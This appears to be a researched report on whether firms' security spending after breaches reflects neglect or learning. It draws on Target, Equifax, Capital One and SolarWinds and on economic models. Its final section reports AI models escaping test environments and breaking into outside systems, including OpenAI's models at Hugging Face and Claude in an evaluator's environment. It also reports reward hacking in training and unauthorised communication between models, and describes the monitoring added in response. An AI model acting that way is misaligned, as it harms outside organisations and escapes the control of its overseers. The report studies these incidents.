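A firm that defended against everything from the start would pay for some defences that no attacker would ever have tested. British banks added some payment card defences only after criminals changed their methods. When the banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals copied British cards and used them abroad in cash machines that lacked the new protection. They also made more fraudulent purchases by telephone and online. The banks had not expected this so soon, and many later supplied card readers for online transactions.

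Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for a firm that has a $1 million asset, faces 25 possible threats and loses $25,000 from each successful attack. They compared a firm that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the firm chooses once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if it can add more | Rounds with an attack |
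|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 percent | 11 | 0 percent |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4 percent | 9 | 6.1 percent |
| High (4) | 0 | 100 percent | 7 | 15.7 percent |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100 percent | 3 | 32.7 percent |

With moderate uncertainty, a firm that can add defences later suffers more than twice as many attacks as one that has to choose its defences once, but it gets a better return on its security spending, 52.8 percent compared with 31.2 percent. When uncertainty is high, a firm that has to choose once gives up on defence because it cannot tell which threats matter. A firm that can respond later still finds some early defence worthwhile. Böhme and Moore conclude that many breaches may be side effects of a sensible strategy, and that a firm can rationally leave itself open even to known threats it could have blocked.

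This justifies a small initial budget better than it justifies a large increase after an attack. If every defence costs the same, a firm that starts with nine and adds one after an attack increases its spending by 11 percent. Even a firm that starts with three increases it by only a third. To justify doubling its budget after one attack, a firm would have to learn about several weaknesses at once, perhaps from a full investigation.

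The losses in the example are also small, at 2.5 percent of the asset per attack, so a firm can afford to learn from several. Böhme and Moore found, however, that if defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain firm buys more protection early instead of waiting.

This excuse for a small budget also no longer holds once the firm knows which weakness attackers will find easiest to exploit. A public warning about a serious and easily exploited flaw, such as the warning Equifax received, gives the firm much of that information before any attack.

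### Can a firm rely on reacting?

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that under certain conditions a firm that responds to past attacks can do almost as well as one that plans its defences in advance. They represent a computer network as points joined by connections. An attacker moves from point to point, collects a reward at some of them, and pays more to use a connection that the firm has defended well. In each round the firm divides a fixed budget among the connections, and the attacker then chooses a route.

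The planning firm knows the whole network but has to divide its budget the same way throughout. The reacting firm starts with no knowledge of the network and discovers a connection only when someone attacks through it. It gradually moves money towards the connections that attackers use most, giving extra weight to those that are cheap to defend. It takes account of all previous attacks, so it does not spend everything on blocking the latest one.

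Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against the reacting firm exceeds the profit against any such fixed plan by no more than

B × √(log n ÷ 2T) + B × (log n + c) ÷ T,

where B is the firm's budget, n is the number of connections, T is the number of rounds and c reflects how hard the connections are to defend. The limit shrinks as the number of rounds grows. With 100 connections and c equal to 1, it is about 21 percent of the budget after 100 rounds and 5 percent after 1,000. After ten rounds it is slightly more than the whole budget, so the theorem gives the firm no useful assurance.

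Reacting to attacks can even work better than planning ahead when the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a firm has ten equally exposed databases and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one can only divide the budget equally, which gives the attacker ten times the return possible if the whole budget had gone to defending the valuable database. A firm that reacts learns which database matters by watching where the attacks go.

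The theorem excuses a reactive firm only if:

- it can survive many attacks;
- it sees how each attack happened;
- it can move staff and money to new tasks at little cost;
- its defences make attacks gradually more expensive, with no sudden threshold.

Large companies face small attacks constantly, so they may meet these conditions for password guessing or card fraud, but they are less likely to meet them for a theft of 100 million records. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reaction is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because the firm gets no later chance to use what it has learned. Reaction is a poor defence against irreversible losses for the same reason.

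Their comparison also favours the reacting firm by assuming a fixed plan, which most real planners can revise. Barth and colleagues report similar results if the planner may change course a fixed number of times, but a good security team might do so whenever it receives a new warning. Kwon and Johnson's study of American hospitals favoured investment before a breach, but it does not contradict the theorem, because few hospitals have enough serious breaches to learn in the way the theorem requires.

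Most importantly, both firms in the theorem have the same budget. The theorem is about where to spend money, so it cannot show that a small total was enough. It also does not explain a jump in total spending, because the reacting firm pays for better defences in one place by taking money from another. Capital One similarly said it would fund extra security from its existing budget.

### Losses that fall on other people

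The firms in these models consider only their own losses. In 2015, Gordon and colleagues extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include losses that fall on outsiders by making L the total loss instead of the firm's own.

Suppose that a breach at the firm with the $9.5 million budget would cost outsiders $4 billion, in addition to the firm's $1 billion. The best budget for society before the breach is

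(√(0.1 × 0.038 × 5,000) − 1) ÷ 0.1 = 33.6,

or $33.6 million. The firm therefore spends little more than a quarter of what society would want, although its managers have calculated correctly. After a breach they raise the budget to $23.9 million, which is still below the amount society would have wanted when the risk looked low. On the new estimate of the risk, society's best budget has grown to $65.7 million. A large jump can thus follow a budget that served the owners well and still leave the firm spending too little for everyone else.

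The calculation assumes that better security prevents attacks instead of moving them elsewhere. If security only diverts attackers to a competitor, the firm's gain is partly the competitor's loss, and the best budget for society could be lower. Farrow and Szanton included this diversion in their version of the model. They also used legal cases to estimate outsiders' losses and how much of those losses the law makes firms pay. The amount firms must pay counts as part of their own L.

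Customers could have a similar effect if they stopped buying from breached firms. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for this after the home improvement chain Home Depot lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. It used one large bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the announcement. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so there was no obvious comparison group. The researchers reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily if a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, was close by, so they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not.

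Sales changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the result held when the researchers used other distances. They conclude that laws requiring firms to announce breaches may do little to improve security if customers do not punish the firms. They also note that thieves had already used a version of the same malware to steal from Target, yet the publicity apparently did not lead Home Depot to protect itself.

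But the study could have missed a substantial effect. Its margin of error for sales at Home Depot stores near a Lowe's, relative to the other Home Depot stores, runs from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 19 percent. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of much more than 5 percent unlikely. Neither estimate would show a fall that affected all Home Depot stores equally, for instance because customers postponed repairs or went to small local shops.

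Other evidence is mixed. Hydari and colleagues describe a study by Janakiraman and others of a retailer with several sales channels, such as shops and a website, only one of which was breached. Customers of that channel spent less there, but some moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded with time. Target reported weaker sales after its breach, and Kamiya and colleagues found large losses for shareholders when attackers took financial data. Gordon and colleagues found in four case studies of breached firms that breaches often hurt the year's earnings significantly but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price.

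If the penalties are small, the Gordon-Loeb formula can justify spending very little. With v at 3.8 percent and α at 0.1, a firm's best budget is zero unless a breach would cost it more than $263 million. A sensible company would still spend something, since basic protection such as passwords is cheap and also prevents many small losses.

### Would a spending minimum help?

Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested whether governments should require a minimum level of security spending. They simulated 5,000 firms, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers, using real data for inputs such as ransom size. In each round, a firm invested in security, bought insurance or did neither, depending on which option minimized its own expected loss. The attackers struck when they expected to make money and could afford the attempt.

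When the firms were free to choose, they lost all their wealth in every one of 100 runs. Most of them spent nothing on security in the early rounds. The attackers robbed the weakest firms first and used the money to attack stronger ones, so one firm's poor security eventually harmed the others.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every firm to invest a fixed share of its wealth in security each round. A 1 percent minimum did not save the firms, which now lost most of their money to security spending instead of ransoms. With a 2 percent minimum, the average firm could stop more than 70 percent of attacks within about ten rounds. The attackers had not yet grown rich enough to overcome such defences, and they gave up. The firms kept a substantial part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1 percent rule. Requiring insurance made almost no difference.

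The mechanism is plausible, but the 2 percent figure is much less reliable, for several reasons:

- The simulation ends after 50 rounds without an attack. In an economy without growth, a firm that pays 2 percent of its wealth every round has about a third left after 55 rounds and almost nothing after 700. The 1 percent simulation lasted about 700 rounds, so some of the apparent saving comes from stopping earlier.
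- When the researchers let firms grow by 1 percent or more per round, the firms outgrew their losses even though they let their security fall to nothing. Hastings and Sethumadhavan call the model highly sensitive to growth and decline to draw strong conclusions from that test.
- The firms' choices were perfect only in a narrow sense. They minimised their losses for the coming round, although part of each security investment kept its value for later rounds. Firms that looked further ahead might have invested more without any rule.
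- The researchers based the attack rate on yearly figures, so a round is roughly a year. Without a minimum, the firms took about 500 rounds to lose half their wealth.

A real minimum could also go wrong if it specified what firms must buy. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed security budget and already divides it well, a rule that changes the division will make the firm less secure. A minimum for total spending avoids this problem, but the firm may spend the extra money on measures that look good to an inspector.

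Making firms pay for the losses they cause may be a better way to improve the security they buy. Hydari and colleagues cite security engineer Ross Anderson's argument about banks in the early 1990s. American banks generally had to bear the cost of disputed card transactions, whereas British banks could often insist that the customer was at fault. According to Anderson, British banks spent more on security, mainly to show that they had taken proper care, but were less well protected than American banks.

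## What evidence separates neglect from learning in the four cases?

The evidence of neglect is strong for Equifax, moderate for Capital One and incomplete for Target. SolarWinds probably neglected some of its security too, but it also learned something new from the attack. In all four cases, the best evidence is what the company knew before the breach, and the size of its later spending adds little.

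### Five tests

Each explanation of a post-breach jump makes predictions, and outsiders can check some of them.

1. Had anyone warned the company about the specific weakness? If managers neglected security, there should often be an earlier warning that they could have acted on cheaply. If they learned from the breach, earlier warnings should be missing, vague or about something else.
2. Did the breach reveal anything new about attackers? Rational updating needs news, such as an unfamiliar method or a larger loss than anyone had seen. An attack that uses a known method on a known flaw mostly teaches the company about itself.
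3. Did unbreached rivals raise their security budgets too? They should if the breach was news about the whole industry.
4. Did an authority compel the spending, or had the company already planned it? In either case the jump shows little about what managers now thought of the old budget.
5. Did the increase last once public attention faded? Learning and the correction of neglect both predict a lasting rise, while overreaction and reputation management predict that much of it will disappear.

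What a company spends money on after a breach can also suggest whether it is managing its reputation. *Hacking corporate reputations* reports that firms raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker after breaches, but only when the breach had exposed employees' own records. Companies trying to repair their reputations spend on the people who were hurt, while security spending should fix the weakness that was exploited. Target's chip-card readers were visible to every shopper but did not address how the intruders got into the network, so reputation may have been one reason Target announced them so soon.

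Evidence is strong when it would be common under one explanation and rare under the other. Suppose 90 percent of neglectful companies have an internal document complaining about weak security, but so do 60 percent of careful ones. Someone who thought neglect and care equally likely should respond to such a document by putting the chance of neglect at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

Now suppose that 50 percent of neglectful companies, but only 5 percent of careful ones, would leave a publicly announced and easily exploited flaw open for two months. Finding that raises the chance to

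0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 91 percent.

These percentages are invented, but the SEC's quotations from SolarWinds are closer to the first kind of evidence and Equifax's unpatched flaw is closer to the second.

### How unbreached firms respond

Companies react to breaches at similar firms. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches* (Ashraf, 2022) reports that after such breaches, unbreached companies had fewer material weaknesses (serious flaws in the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate). The result held when counting only IT weaknesses. The companies were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

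This suggests that managers treated another firm's breach as information about their own risk. It is also some evidence of neglect in the industry, because companies could presumably have fixed some of those weaknesses earlier. If news of another firm's loss was enough to prompt the fixes, the obstacle may have been inattention more than a lack of money.

A doctoral thesis, *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, found that other companies became more likely to choose new directors with IT skills after Target's breach, but not after Equifax's. The IT-skilled directors appointed after Equifax's breach had less experience and higher pay, which suggests that companies were competing for a limited number of candidates. The Equifax result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies had stopped caring about breaches, since a company's response may not show up in its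 appointments.

According to the thesis, both breaches raised other firms' perception of risk but not their actual risk. The claim about actual risk is doubtful for retailers after the Target breach, since thieves used a version of the same malware against Home Depot.

Some firms prepare to absorb a loss instead of preventing it. Garg's *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* found that attacked firms raised their cash from 23 percent of assets to almost 27 percent and kept it high for years. Similar firms in the same industry and area also built up cash. This is decent evidence that they thought the risk had risen, but not that they spent more on defence. *From Shares to Shields* found another lasting change at peer firms. After the first noticeable breach in an industry, companies with employee share ownership plans had 7 to 10 percent more employee owners. The link to security is less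 direct here, because companies have many other reasons to give their staff shares.

Investors seem to see a breach as more of a problem for the breached firm than for its industry. According to *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, they treated a breach at one firm as an opportunity for its competitors, but one firm's new security investment as good for competitors too. The first finding suggests that investors expected customers to switch to competitors and worried less that those competitors would be breached next. But a competitor could gain enough customers to raise its share price even if it also had to spend more on security.

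Companies rarely publish their security budgets, and these findings don't cover them. Mandel (2014) wrote in *Sony Hack, Guardrails, and Job Creation* that companies were increasing security funding after the attacks on Target, Home Depot, JPMorgan Chase and Sony. This short think-tank commentary is weak evidence of how much they added.

With better figures, an outsider could divide a breached firm's spending increase into parts. Suppose the firm raises its security budget by 30 percent, its unbreached rivals raise theirs by 12 percent and firms in unrelated industries by 8 percent. The general trend then accounts for 8 percentage points and news about the industry for perhaps another 4. The remaining 18 points are specific to the victim and could reflect neglect, compulsion, fear or what the victim learned about its own systems. The finding that ransomware victims added more kinds of security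 product than matched organisations did concerns this victim-specific part, so it cannot separate those causes either.

### When a jump overshoots

A risk that comes easily to mind can seem more likely than it is. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, tested whether this affects company managers. When a hurricane struck an area, they compared nearby firms that it had missed by chance with firms farther away.

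Hurricanes suit this test because one strike doesn't help predict when the next will come. About two a year have hit the US mainland since 1850, with no upward or downward trend. A manager whose firm narrowly escaped one therefore had no new reason to think the danger was greater.

Yet the nearby firms increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets relative to more distant firms, or about $15 million on average. The increase built up over four quarters and then disappeared during the following year. The nearby firms were also more likely to mention hurricane risk in regulatory filings, but this effect was gone two years after the hurricane. Firms raised their cash the first and second time a hurricane came close, but not after that.

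Learning is a poor explanation for such a quick reversal. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, for an average of 6 percent. After a disaster, the manager should raise that average to 8.7 percent. Two quiet years should lower it only to 8.5 percent, and it would take about 19 quiet years to get back to 6 percent. If managers had learned from the hurricane, they would have kept the extra cash much longer than they did.

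Dessaint and Matray also point to the size of the increase. A hurricane reduced the market value of the firms it hit by $14 million on average, and the chance of a major hurricane hitting one of the nearby firms was only 6 percent. The expected loss was therefore

0.06 × $14 million = $0.84 million,

but the firms set aside about as much as the whole loss. This is less convincing than the reversal, because a firm that wants to be able to cover a $14 million loss needs about that much cash whether the chance is 6 percent or 12 percent.

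Nearby firms' sales and income showed no change that would explain the extra cash, which is evidence against the possibility that the hurricane indirectly harmed them by disrupting the local economy. American firms exposed to earthquakes also increased their cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could not have disrupted the firms' local economies.

Professional investors make a similar mistake. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* that fund managers in a disaster region avoided the region's shares much more than distant managers did. The effect faded with time and distance, and the researchers concluded that the nearby managers were not acting on better information.

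These studies show that experienced managers can respond strongly to a frightening event even when their earlier protection was reasonable. They do not show how much of a jump in security spending is overreaction, because a breach differs from a hurricane. Attackers reuse methods that work, so a breach at a similar firm often means that the danger is greater.

Security spending is also harder to reverse than saving. A firm can quickly spend its extra cash or return it to shareholders, but one that has hired 200 security specialists in a panic may keep most of them after the panic ends. A lasting increase in security spending is therefore only modest evidence that managers learned something.

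### The tests applied to the four companies

The rating in brackets shows how well the evidence supports the answer, not how badly the answer reflects on the company.

| Test | Target | Equifax | Capital One | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it leave a weakness it had been warned about? | Probably, in its registers (moderate) | Yes (strong) | Probably, in its cloud controls (moderate) | Yes for access controls, but perhaps not the route the attackers used (weak) |
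| Did the breach reveal anything new about attackers? | Little; Visa had described this type of malware (moderate) | Little; the flaw was public (strong) | Little; experts knew of the gap (moderate) | Yes; a state reached thousands of customers through one supplier (moderate) |
| Did unbreached rivals raise their budgets? | Probably (weak) | Unknown, though two rivals had already fixed the flaw (none) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) |
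| Was the spending compelled or planned? | Chip cards mostly planned (moderate); much of the team's growth probably new (weak) | Partly compelled (moderate) | Management changes compelled (strong); spending unknown (none) | Apparently neither (weak) |
| Did the increase last? | Yes, in the size of the team (moderate) | Yes, though a settlement set a minimum (moderate) | Unknown (none) | The programme continued, at unknown cost (weak) |

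The row on rivals' budgets is nearly empty, although that test would best show whether a breach revealed something new about the whole industry. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first two rows.

### Ignored warnings and hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. It makes a warning that came before a breach look more important than the hundreds of similar warnings that no breach followed. The House Oversight Committee staff called Equifax's breach "entirely preventable" 15 months after the company announced it, when everyone knew which flaw had mattered. Böhme and Moore also warn against condemning companies whose security merely looks lax in press reports.

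Equifax's best defence is that it had more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities in 2015 and could not have known which kind would matter. Suppose each had a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing an $80 million loss. Fixing one would save an expected $800 a year, which might not cover the cost of the work. But the chance of at least one causing the loss would be about 8 percent a year, for an expected loss of about $6.5 million a year. So it was unreasonable for Equifax to tolerate a process that left thousands of flaws open, even if it could reasonably ignore any one of them.

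The defence is even weaker for the Struts flaw, because a government warning had singled it out and Equifax's two main competitors had fixed it. Neglect is therefore the best explanation at Equifax, at least for the failures in patching, scanning and follow-up. This conclusion does not depend on the $1.25 billion programme the company announced, and it does not show that the old technology budget was too small by anything close to that amount.

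Capital One more likely than not neglected its security, but mainly by failing to follow up, and its security budget may have been large enough. The bank had four years to improve a poor risk assessment. After the breach, it was able to add a check for this flaw to its existing scans, so the fix was probably available earlier at little cost. In the bank's defence, it moved to the cloud early, other organisations may have had the same gap, and the regulator had the benefit of hindsight.

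Hindsight matters most in Target's case. Its staff reviewed a few hundred events a day, or about 110,000 a year at 300 a day, and an investigator who knows about the breach can easily find the few alerts that mattered. But those alerts were urgent and repeated, and Target's staff had reportedly raised concerns about the registers before the attack. If managers ignored those concerns, Target was neglectful in much the same way as Equifax. If they were already working on a fix, Target looks more like a company with ordinary defences that handled an alert badly. The public evidence slightly favours neglect. The $100 million chip-card programme has almost no bearing on the question.

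SolarWinds shows signs of both neglect and learning. Its staff had complained about access controls for two years, so it probably underinvested there. Attackers had tampered with software updates before 2020, but a spy service that patiently altered one supplier's product to reach nearly 18,000 customers was a stronger opponent than most software companies had planned for. Building each product several times in separate environments looks like a reasonable response to what the attack revealed. The company might not have been able to justify the cost two years earlier, when it had only its own losses to consider.

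### When everyone did the same

SolarWinds said its practices were consistent with its industry's. This is a real defence for a single company, because other firms' choices are evidence of what a competent manager would have concluded from the information available at the time. A critic who calls one firm unusually careless has to explain why so many others chose the same level of security.

This defence is stronger if the other firms decided independently. Suppose nine firms are deciding whether a security measure is worth buying, and each has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time if they decide independently, but only 70 percent of the time if eight of them copy the ninth. Security managers often follow standards and respected firms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had decided independently.

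Matching the industry average is no defence when the charge is against the whole industry, because the average itself may be too low. Ten shops like the one in the earlier example could each turn down the $2 million monitoring system, correctly judging that it would save the shop only $0.8 million a year. Every shop would be in line with its peers, but the shops, their customers and their banks would together be $20 million a year worse off. Böhme and Moore accept this limit on their own defence of low spending, since their model leaves out the public's losses, and they allow that a policy response may be necessary.

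Showing that a whole industry neglected security therefore requires comparing what better security would cost all the firms with what it would save everyone. A single company can defend itself by showing that it did no worse than its peers, but Equifax cannot, because its main competitors did better. Target can use this defence for its chip cards, since most American cards had no chip in 2013, but not for the unanswered alerts. The organisations later hit by ransomware perhaps have the strongest case, because they started with almost the same security products as those that escaped. But neither group's products covered much, so nearly all of these organisations had too little protection, even though each victim could truthfully say that it was no worse than its peers.

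## Have AI developers raised security spending before or after incidents?

AI developers have raised security spending both before and after incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in spring 2026, before it knew that any of its models had broken into an outside system. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring after such break-ins came to light. It is fairly clear when the companies took these measures, but not how much they spent on them.

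### Intrusions, model break-ins and theft

A security incident at an AI developer can be any of three things:

- Intruders get into the developer's systems, as one did at OpenAI in 2023.
- The developer's own models get into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026.
- Thieves copy the model weights.

The intrusion at OpenAI is the closest parallel to the breaches at Target and Equifax. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his account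 of its security.

In June 2024, more than a year after the intrusion and a few weeks before the press reported it, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. The appointment looks like the new oversight that followed the older breaches. OpenAI may have been responding to the intrusion, but it may instead have been preparing for bad publicity or planning for more valuable models.

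No leading AI developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights by mid-November 2026. Meta's LLaMA weights appeared on a public file-sharing network in March 2023, but Meta had already been giving them to approved researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists weight theft among the "usual risks" without reporting a case. The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a developer that discovered one might not disclose it. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion private for over a year.

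When a model breaks into another organisation, that organisation suffers first. The developer's own losses are limited to any compensation it later pays, damage to its reputation and delays to its work, so there is a particular risk that it will spend less on security than would be best for society.

### What Anthropic did before it knew of a loss

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection for the model's weights, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require this. Its security commitments of 2024 and 2025 also included sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices. No publicly known theft had prompted these investments.

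The policy has since weakened in one respect. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But the policy can still require more protection before any loss occurs. Anthropic told investors on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

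The largest known effort began in early April 2026, after Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older controls could not handle. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and improved monitoring of its machines.

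The 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presented the move as one of the changes Anthropic was making after the incidents it disclosed in July. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic described the move in a 31 August post about those incidents, but it makes a temporary effort that was mostly finished by early summer look like a jump that followed a breach.

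The April date comes from Anthropic's own account, just as the claim that Target had an earlier plan for chip cards came from Target. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize what it had done before the incidents. But its account is more detailed than Target's, and hundreds of employees would know if product work had not stopped that spring.

The move cost much less in new spending than in staff time. Suppose each engineer cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the effort (both figures are assumptions). Their time was worth

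150 × $500,000 × 0.25 = $18.75 million.

But Anthropic was already paying these people, so it may have spent nothing extra on their salaries. The larger loss, as at SolarWinds, was probably from postponing product features.

### Faults found during training

Anthropic also spent time that spring on a problem the older companies did not have. Its product could learn to misbehave, because its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and are rewarded for success. If a task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating.

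In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of this. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that managed them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults and put them back only after fixing them. Anthropic was responding to known problems, but it did not yet know of any harm to outsiders.

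A later experiment suggests what the work may have prevented. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated security tests. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

This evidence is useful but limited, because Anthropic tested its own work and trained the experimental model on a high concentration of faulty tasks. A normal training run with less checking might have had a much milder result. The checks were also imperfect, since human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, as Target's security team may have done in 2013.

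### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. It also added monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if staff could not resolve the alert in that time, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

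These investments responded to what the attack had revealed, but some warning signs had come earlier. Congressman Greg Casar (2026), citing OpenAI's own report, wrote that an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May but that nobody escalated it as significant. This failure to escalate resembles Target's unanswered alerts and is better evidence of neglect than the new monitoring is.

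But the May warning may not have pointed clearly to an attack on another company. The attack also provided new information, because the models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. So OpenAI probably had both a warning it should have followed up and a good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

### What Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. All three took place in an outside evaluator's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models were running without their usual protections against hacking because the tests were meant to measure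 what they could do.

Anthropic confirmed that OpenAI's announcement had prompted its review, which makes this an unusually clear case of one company learning from another's disclosure. Researchers studying older breaches had to infer such learning from changes in accounting controls or board appointments.

It is also evidence that Anthropic could have found the problem cheaply. The review covered 141,006 test runs and had found the three incidents within a week. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Suppose each incident was visible in one transcript and Anthropic checked 1 percent of them at random. Its chance of finding at least one incident was then

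1 − 0.99³ = 3 percent.

Checking 10 percent would raise the chance to 27 percent. Software does most of the reading, so checking every transcript would probably have cost little compared with running the tests.

Anthropic probably underinvested in watching its tests, at least judged by what was best for everyone affected. It had already seen that models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, the two behaviours it blames for the incidents. It also admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. However, few people had thought of a misconfigured test as a likely route to an attack on a real company.

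It is still unclear whether anyone had warned Anthropic about this weakness. Casar complained in September that the company had not answered that question or said whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before 23 July. He also wanted to know which models and dates the review had covered. He was pressing the company for its records and had reason to present its answers unfavourably, but these are the right questions for judging whether it was negligent.

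The April security effort focused on Anthropic's own systems, and the company later said it had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Böhme and Moore's model predicts this kind of error because a firm that defends itself early has to guess where it is weakest. The earliest break-in happened the month the effort began, and none of the new controls revealed it.

### Pauses and monitoring at Anthropic

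After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to better isolated systems and asked outside evaluators to adopt stricter rules. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also reported (on 4 August) that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

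Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

The table sets out when the main measures began.

| Measure | Began or announced | What the company knew |
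|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stricter protection of weights | May 2025 | No publicly known theft |
| Anthropic's company-wide security effort | Early April 2026 | Rising risk, but no known break-in by its models |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training tasks | April 2026 | Faults in training, but no known harm to outsiders |
| Anthropic's review of test runs | 23 July 2026 | OpenAI's incident, but not its own |
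| OpenAI's two-week training pause | August 2026 | Its own incident |
| Anthropic's pauses and new monitoring | Late July and August 2026 | Its own incidents and OpenAI's |

Reputation may explain part of the response. Nolan noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and some people in the industry thought the letter had led to the pauses. Public statements are an easy way to reassure investors and staff, but halting training delays the product a developer hopes to sell, so a pause is somewhat better evidence that managers took the risk seriously.

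The measures may still be too narrow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. Monitoring can stop an attack in progress, but only if it detects the attack in time.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026. The filing warns that states, criminals or the company's own staff could gain access to its models and data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that people might take jobs at Anthropic under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over secrets.

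The SEC had accused SolarWinds of disclosing only generic risks while it knew of specific ones. Anthropic's prospectus went beyond generic risks by citing the recent incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that the prospectus also disclosed that security concerns had delayed the training of a powerful new model.

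The company warns in its prospectus that after a catastrophe, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Insurers have also been withdrawing from covering ordinary AI risks. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

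Going without insurance gives a developer more reason to spend on security, but only for losses up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause $4 trillion of harm. A security measure that cut the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth

0.001 × $4 trillion = $4 billion

to society, but at most $1 billion to the owners, who cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it cost $2 billion, they would be better off without it.

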